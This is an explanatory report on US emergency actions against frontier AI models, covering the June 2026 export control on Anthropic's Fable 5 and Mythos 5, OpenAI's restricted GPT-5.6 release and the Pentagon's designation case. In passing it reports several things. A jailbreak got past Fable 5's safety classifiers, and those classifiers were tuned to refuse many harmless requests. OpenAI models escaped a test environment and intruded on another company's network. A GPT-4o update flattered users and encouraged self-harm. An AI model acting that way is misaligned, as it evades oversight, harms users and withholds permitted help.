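# Consistency and Due Process in Emergency Government Action Against Frontier AI Models

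## What an emergency intervention is, and the legal ideas it raises

An emergency intervention against an AI model is sudden government action that stops, restricts or recalls a named model before the ordinary procedure is complete. A law that sets testing rules for every large model is not an emergency intervention, because it doesn't target a particular model or company and companies can anticipate it. Neither is a company's decision to withdraw its own product. In the best-known case, in June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two models for every user until the department withdrew the order 18 days later. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

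Within days, policy researchers and industry critics were complaining that the United States now regulated its most advanced models this way instead of through a clear process, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that things felt "very ad hoc". The law behind that complaint is much older than AI, as American courts have spent more than a century deciding what a government owes people when it seizes their food or closes their premises in an emergency.

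### Frontier models and ordinary recalls

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, a definition close to the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this makes the term a "moving relative benchmark", so a model can drop out of the category without changing once better ones appear.

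US officials also have a narrower label, "covered frontier models", which comes from the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. Developers can ask about their own models under a voluntary scheme, but outsiders cannot check the answer.

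Whether a government can stop a model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run it. Most leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and customers send requests over the internet, so one company controls everyone's access. When a carmaker recalls a car, by contrast, the cars are spread among thousands of owners, some of whom ignore the letter, and most of the cars stay on the road in the meantime. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to "recalling" a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but the company had both affected models off within hours.

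A company can restore a hosted model about as fast as it removed it, so a mistaken shutdown is easier to undo than the destruction of a warehouse of food. But users can't recover what they lose in the meantime, and the government usually doesn't send them a letter. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access in June without warning and had no contractual remedy. A hearing for the company would have helped these users only indirectly.

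A company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. Websites that host such models can take them down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who kept a copy can keep running and sharing it.

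An emergency order can be effective against a closed model at any time, but against an open-weight model only before release. This limit matters more the closer open models come to closed ones in ability. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, against a simulated corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Moonshot had planned to release the full weights by the end of that month. A government that switches off a closed model because of its hacking ability may therefore remove a better tool while a weaker one remains permanently available. Whether that makes the order pointless depends on how much the difference between the two matters to an attacker.

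### Four kinds of tool

In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it was still unclear who should be able to shut a model down, what exactly they would shut down, and when doing so would be justified. This is partly because governments can act against a named model in at least four ways, only one of which resembles a shutdown order.

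- A safety or market-withdrawal order tells a developer to stop offering a model because it is dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would create such a power in the United States. The Department of Homeland Security could use it in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines, according to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend.
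- An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The Commerce Department can impose one on a single company by "is-informed" letter, which is non-public and takes effect at once, without rulemaking.
- Exclusion from government purchasing leaves the model on the market and stops public bodies, and sometimes their contractors, from using it. The American version at issue is the supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier might sabotage or subvert government systems.
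- An informal request comes with no order at all, only an official who asks and a company that knows what happened to the last one to refuse. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to.

The export control is the only tool in this list that Congress did not design to stop a product at home. The Commerce Department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the department had earlier sent is-informed letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China. Two features extend the control's effect within the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export, so a control can apply to a company's own foreign engineers. Also, a company that cannot tell its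 foreign users from its American ones has to cut off both. Rozenshtein thinks the legal theory is plausible but unsettled, because it is far from clear that using a model remotely is an "export".

The tools also differ in the records they leave. A safety order under a statute gives a judge a document to review and a legal standard to apply. An is-informed letter gives the company a document that the public cannot read. A request may leave no written record, and then there is no decision to appeal. It is also hard to prove that a request was a threat. The Center for American Progress calls the June export controls an "implicit threat" to every later model, and OpenAI had very likely noticed them two weeks before its own launch. But OpenAI described the limited release as part of its continuing work with the government, and it is unclear what would have happened if it had refused.

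A company can carry out a safety order only if it has the technical means to do so. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. An opinion piece in CyberScoop opposes the bill because of this requirement. It compares the mandatory switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan to build government access into encrypted phones, and argues that attackers could exploit the same mechanism officials use. Someone could accept this engineering objection without disputing the government's power to give the order.

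### The legal vocabulary

Most of the legal ideas are easier to see in a bakery.

Procedural due process is the constitutional duty to give notice and a chance to answer when the government takes away a protected interest, such as property or a licence. A city that wants to revoke a bakery's licence must tell the owner what it thinks is wrong and let her reply, though it may still revoke the licence afterwards. Courts decide how much procedure is required by using a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper mainly about rights that AI systems might one day hold, lists the three factors that courts weigh: the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure produces a mistake (together with how much extra safeguards would help), and the government's own interest. Closing the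 bakery for a weekend requires less procedure than closing it permanently because the owner loses less.

The timing of due process can also vary. Pre-deprivation process gives the owner notice and a chance to answer before the government acts. In post-deprivation process, the government acts first but still owes the owner both afterwards. Revoking the bakery's licence would normally require pre-deprivation process. Quarantine is the standard example of post-deprivation process, because officials confine a traveller who may be infectious before hearing objections. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* says that an immediate threat to the public allows the suspension of some due process rights "in limited circumstances".

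Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, US courts set aside agency action that lacks a reasoned explanation fitting the evidence. The test comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Suppose a federal agency bans an oven cleaner because it leaves a toxic residue, but the agency's own tests found no residue. A judge can strike down the ban without expertise in ovens and without deciding whether the ban was wise. For AI models, the evidence will often be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block.

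Equal treatment is the duty to treat like cases alike, or to give a legitimate reason for the difference. Suppose two neighboring bakeries have the same mouse infestation, and the inspector closes only one. The difference is justified if the other bakery had already sealed the hole the mice came through, but not if its owner was spared for playing golf with the inspector.

Pretext is a stated reason that is not the real reason for a decision. For example, an inspector might cite mice that really are there, but have come because the owner put up a poster for the mayor's opponent. Pretext is difficult for courts because the stated reason may be true, in which case checking the evidence will find nothing wrong. People who suspect pretext therefore often point to unequal treatment. If the inspector knew about mice next door and did nothing, the mice probably weren't the real reason for the inspection.

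Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry or firm steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. For example, the biggest bakery in town might train the inspectors, who then come to regard its expensive ovens as the minimum for hygiene. Capture differs from pretext because a captured official can believe the stated reason for a decision, which also makes capture harder to detect. The remedy is to keep regulators separate from the firms they regulate or, in a sports analogy quoted by Axios, to keep the referee apart from the players.

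A sunset is a date on which a measure lapses unless someone renews it. If the closure order expires after 14 days, the inspector has to justify another 14. If it has no end date, the owner has to persuade the inspector to reopen a file he has no reason to look at.

### Two sorts of consistency

People who call the government's treatment of AI companies inconsistent may mean that it treats comparable models differently at a given moment (inconsistency across companies). Or they may mean that it has departed from an announced policy without explaining why (inconsistency over time).

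The June order drew both. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what had alarmed the government, and Rozenshtein wrote that officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. This is a complaint about consistency across companies, and its merit depends on whether the models and their safeguards were comparable, a technical question that the two sides disputed.

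The complaint about time needs no such comparison. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* observes that the president had told agencies to build a voluntary framework for reviewing new models only ten days before the Commerce Department cut off access to one. That instruction came in an executive order of 2 June, which also disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models. The disclaimer has less legal effect than it seems to, because it says only that nothing in its own section authorises mandatory licensing. The order's closing provisions leave every agency's existing statutory powers intact and create no right that a company could enforce in court. The department departed from a policy that developers had reason to rely on, but it is much harder to argue that it broke the order.

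A government can have either sort of consistency without the other. If officials had shut down every comparable model that same evening, they would have treated the companies alike but surprised all of them. If they had announced years ago that one favoured firm would always be exempt, and kept to that rule, everyone could have predicted the result, but the other firms would still have had a grievance about unequal treatment.

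### Three positions and five questions

There are three positions on how a government should use this kind of power. The first is that executive officials should be able to stop a model immediately when harm may be hours away, and argue about it later. The second is that officials already have strong powers under existing law, and should use them only with the notice, reasons and even-handedness that the Constitution and the APA require. The third is that Congress should pass a new statute that explicitly gives the executive a limited emergency power to stop a model and sets the conditions for using it.

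The campaign group ControlAI makes the precautionary case for acting first. Its *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a regulator who must "pull the plug" on several companies at once, and concludes that no infrastructure for doing so exists. The Center for American Progress, though a severe critic of the administration, wants Congress to consider a statute giving the president a clear temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also asked for a statutory process on the day it lost its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay earlier that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, which makes the request look less like special pleading.

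The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Is there time for notice and a hearing before the government acts? Since a company can switch off a hosted model within hours, officials can afford to wait longer than they could with a slower remedy, unless the harm is just as fast.
2. Can courts test the government's reasons, when those reasons are technical and often classified?
3. When must the government treat two models alike? Two models may find the same software flaws and still differ in their safeguards, or in how many people use them.
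4. Does discretion let companies and officials bend the decision? A quick, private procedure has fewer people in the room, and a rival's tip or a politician's grudge then counts for more.
5. What do sudden orders cost in predictability and legitimacy? A mistaken shutdown of 18 days is a small loss if one counts only the 18 days, and a much larger one if developers, customers and allied governments spend the following years planning around the next letter.

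## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, and the release controls that followed

### The executive order and the launch

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but held off over worries that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar version on 2 June.

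The signed order, number 14409, disclaims mandatory licensing. It gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Developers could let the government examine a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and the government could help choose those partners. The White House put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security in charge and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, but the Commerce Department was the one that acted ten days later.

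Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. One important safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block it when a request looks dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to refuse many harmless requests as well. It also warned at launch that people would probably find jailbreaks, since no developer knows how to prevent all of them.

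Officials knew the launch was coming, but how they responded is less certain. A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government several times and officials did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company went further, saying the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

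Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already strained over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the problem to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had shared an earlier version since April. It began with 12 American firms and then took in about 40 more. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm once the government asked.

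The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If this single report is right, the flaw that surfaced two days after the launch gave officials an opportunity to take a step that some of them already wanted.

### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain an individual licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "until further notice". The requirement covered every foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times.

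Lutnick cited two legal authorities, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

- Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA authorises the department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
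- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that statute, allows the department to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. The ground is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

The second authority concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Mayer Brown called this use of the authority unprecedented, but accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

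For the first authority, the statute requires the department to complete an interagency and public notice process before it identifies an emerging technology. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had done so and, if not, on what basis it had skipped the process, in a letter sent on 18 June (U.S. House, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts behind the department's concern and a chance to remedy the problem.

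Lutnick named a danger in the letter but did not set out the evidence for it. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported his fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details. Bloomberg's reporters read the letter and also found no explanation in it of why the restrictions were necessary, so this part of the complaint doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. Anthropic added that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a flaw.

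Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 pm, while Anthropic's other models stayed available. Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, remarked in passing that a shutdown may also serve a political purpose (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). That is possible, since a total shutdown made the order's effects visible to American customers. But five members of the U.S. Senate (2026), who wrote to the administration in August, accepted Anthropic's explanation that it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

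### What the government and Anthropic say happened

Both sides agree that they spoke before the letter arrived, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered the flaw minor, and that the company kept the models online. They disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours, starting early Friday, trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. If the call came at 1 pm, the order followed four hours and 21 minutes later.

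David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar, gave the government's account on X the next day. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government had found a jailbreak of Fable 5's guardrails, that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that officials "reluctantly" imposed the control after Amodei refused. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Sacks also denied that the control was linked to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. He wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

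According to Anthropic, a tester had used a narrow jailbreak to find a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. On 30 June, Anthropic added that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail it had not mentioned on 12 June. This makes the original finding sound somewhat worse than the company's first statement did, but every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

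Only the government's side has described the refusal. Amodei may have refused to repair the flaw at all, or only to take down a widely used model while his staff repaired it. Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by training a new classifier, and it's hard to see how anyone could have trained and tested one within 90 minutes. If the deadline was real, Anthropic could comply with the demand to "fix it or withdraw it" only by withdrawing the model.

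Both sides may also have been right about how serious the flaw was, because they were measuring different things. Anthropic compared what Fable 5 had actually produced with what other models could produce. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. That claim is about the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards restrict. Someone concerned about those abilities may worry about a bypass that yields only ordinary results, since the next one might yield more. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. The government has not published the technical findings that would show whether Amazon's discovery was a step towards one.

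Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report because Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. Their open letter is good evidence of what network defenders thought of the order, but it's weaker evidence about the flaw because it's unclear how many of the signatories had seen the report.

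Even on the government's account, the flaw explains only part of the order. Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and Anthropic relied instead on restricting who could use it. Lutnick may have covered both models because they share an underlying model, but the decision would make at least as much sense if officials distrusted the partner list.

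### Amazon's warning and the China report

Amazon has not confirmed that it raised the alarm. A spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share details. But several outlets, citing their own sources, have traced the order to Amazon, and Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's researchers wrote the report.

Accounts differ on how the warning reached the government. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw on 11 June, during a call with White House officials about an unrelated topic. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. Politico's source said that the government had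 asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos. Both accounts could be true, but the first suggests that the government was reacting to a complaint, and the second that it had gone looking for problems.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose a good deal from the shutdown. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it did not name the companies or describe what they wanted.

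The claim about China has much less evidence behind it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He cited one unnamed person, and could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

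The claim also changed as journalists repeated it. A day later, Nolan wrote that the group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered, which would have made the emergency much more urgent. By 26 June, the outlet that ran Albergotti's article was reporting a milder concern. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described a worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly the South Korean company. If this was the concern all along, it was about a customer that Anthropic had chosen and, by its own account, had already cut off. That is a much weaker reason for a 90-minute deadline than an intruder exploiting Fable 5 would have been.

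### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met officials almost daily. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts consider such guardrails impossible with current methods.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the partners, which Semafor reported were more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's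 Mythos* (2026), and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the department cared mainly about who could access the underlying model, but it fits less well with an emergency about a flaw in Fable 5's guardrails.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. His second letter to the company that week set conditions for the withdrawal, which the law firm Spencer Fane analysed in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or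 the company broke these commitments.

Anthropic's account of what changed in between has a technical part and a political part. The technical part is the new classifier, which blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those instead. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

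The political part covered much more than the flaw. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of these commitments continued existing work. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Developers and officials had no such agreed scale on 12 June. Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same things is essentially an argument for a low score on the first criterion.

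Lutnick did not say which of these changes persuaded him. His public statement referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that the specific changes or assurances behind the decision were not immediately clear. Another company therefore could not tell whether to build a better classifier or offer the government more access.

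### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was now how they handled models of that calibre. Two weeks earlier, an anonymous official had told Axios that anything at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. So officials had something like a rule, but had not published it.

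OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first letter easing the controls on Anthropic, it gave around 20 companies access to the model. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" these partners' participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer. Fortune (2026) noted that the company described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. OpenAI also argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including network defenders.

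The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source confirmed that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model publicly, which it did on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed this account of the clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

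OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A week earlier, Lutnick had written publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The official's denial and Lutnick's remark are legally compatible, since Fable 5 was under a licence requirement and GPT-5.6 was not. But Lutnick had imposed that requirement within a day of hearing about a problem, so OpenAI could hardly assume the difference would last.

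### The unpublished framework and the September accord

OpenAI had justified the limited release as a stopgap until the government finished the framework Trump had ordered in June. Officials met the 1 August deadline, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that everyone else still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or which trusted partners would get early access.

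The June order doesn't require this much secrecy, since the classification covers the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration was not "going to broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It is reasonable to keep a hacking benchmark from attackers, but that reasoning doesn't obviously extend to the rules on notice and timing. The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* whether it even prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

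The five senators had written on 3 August, the day before the briefing, to ask how a company could answer the government's evidence, how quickly officials would decide, and how they would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability in a way that treated comparable developers alike. They asked for a reply within 30 days. They also wrote that the government "cannot be passive" about abilities like those OpenAI models showed in July, when they escaped a testing environment and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so.

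On 29 September AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors might eventually give companies and officials an independent record to argue from. Such a record would have been useful on 12 June, when the main technical evidence was a report by one of Anthropic's own investors.

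## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, and what the courts ruled

Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated an end to the June shutdown, so no court ruled on it. Two federal courts ruled in 2026 on the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which Sacks said had nothing to do with the June order. In August a judge in California held that the government had illegally blacklisted Anthropic. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, which the Pentagon had issued at the same time under a different statute.

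### Two usage limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two made an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

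In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and officials told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei wanted to keep them partly because he thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with data about Americans. Both limits were already in force when the Pentagon granted the clearance.

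Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", and did not suggest that the models were insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

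In a Truth Social post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate the company. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and said the decision was final. The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes and reached Anthropic a day later.

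- 10 U.S.C. 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The risk has to be that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got into classified networks with malware on a USB drive. It does not require advance notice to the supplier.
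- 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply chain security, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology that an agency buys. It requires notice and a chance to respond before the decision. An agency head can postpone both on determining that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must then provide them as soon as practicable.

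Both statutes also require a written finding that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, while a supplier can contest a section 3252 designation in a trial court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and issued her final judgment on 27 August.

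### The hearing that Anthropic did not get

Lin applied the stigma-plus doctrine, under which damage to a company's reputation triggers due process only if the company also loses a legal right. The Pentagon had formally labelled Anthropic an adversary of the United States, and the company had lost its right to be considered for government contracts. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. She also relied on a ruling from nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit found that Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, had the same kind of interest protected by due process.

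She then applied the *Mathews* balancing test. She accepted that a genuine and urgent security need weighs very heavily, and that a company's eligibility for federal work does too. The result therefore depended on how likely the government's procedure was to produce a mistake and whether officials had been in a hurry.

The likelihood of a mistake was clear because the Pentagon had made one. Lin found that the Pentagon's only risk analysis was a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. An update requires a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers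 test before they approve it. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up this "core misunderstanding" if officials had told the company about their concern. Michael and Amodei were emailing about the contract throughout that week, so officials could easily have asked.

In court, the government instead cited the risk that Anthropic might sabotage a future model before delivering it. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so this risk gave it no reason to act before hearing from the company. Lin contrasted the case with a freeze on the money of a suspected terrorist group, which could empty its accounts if warned. A need for secrecy did not explain the lack of notice either, because the government later filed its entire record on the public docket.

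Lin expected that the Pentagon could often use section 3252 constitutionally without prior notice or a hearing, either because it could show an emergency or because the target was a foreign actor without due process rights. Anthropic won because it was a domestic company with a lot of federal business and the government had not shown an emergency.

### Where the designation exceeded the statute

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin read the definition as covering covert acts, such as planting malicious code, which are quite different from openly insisting on a contract term.

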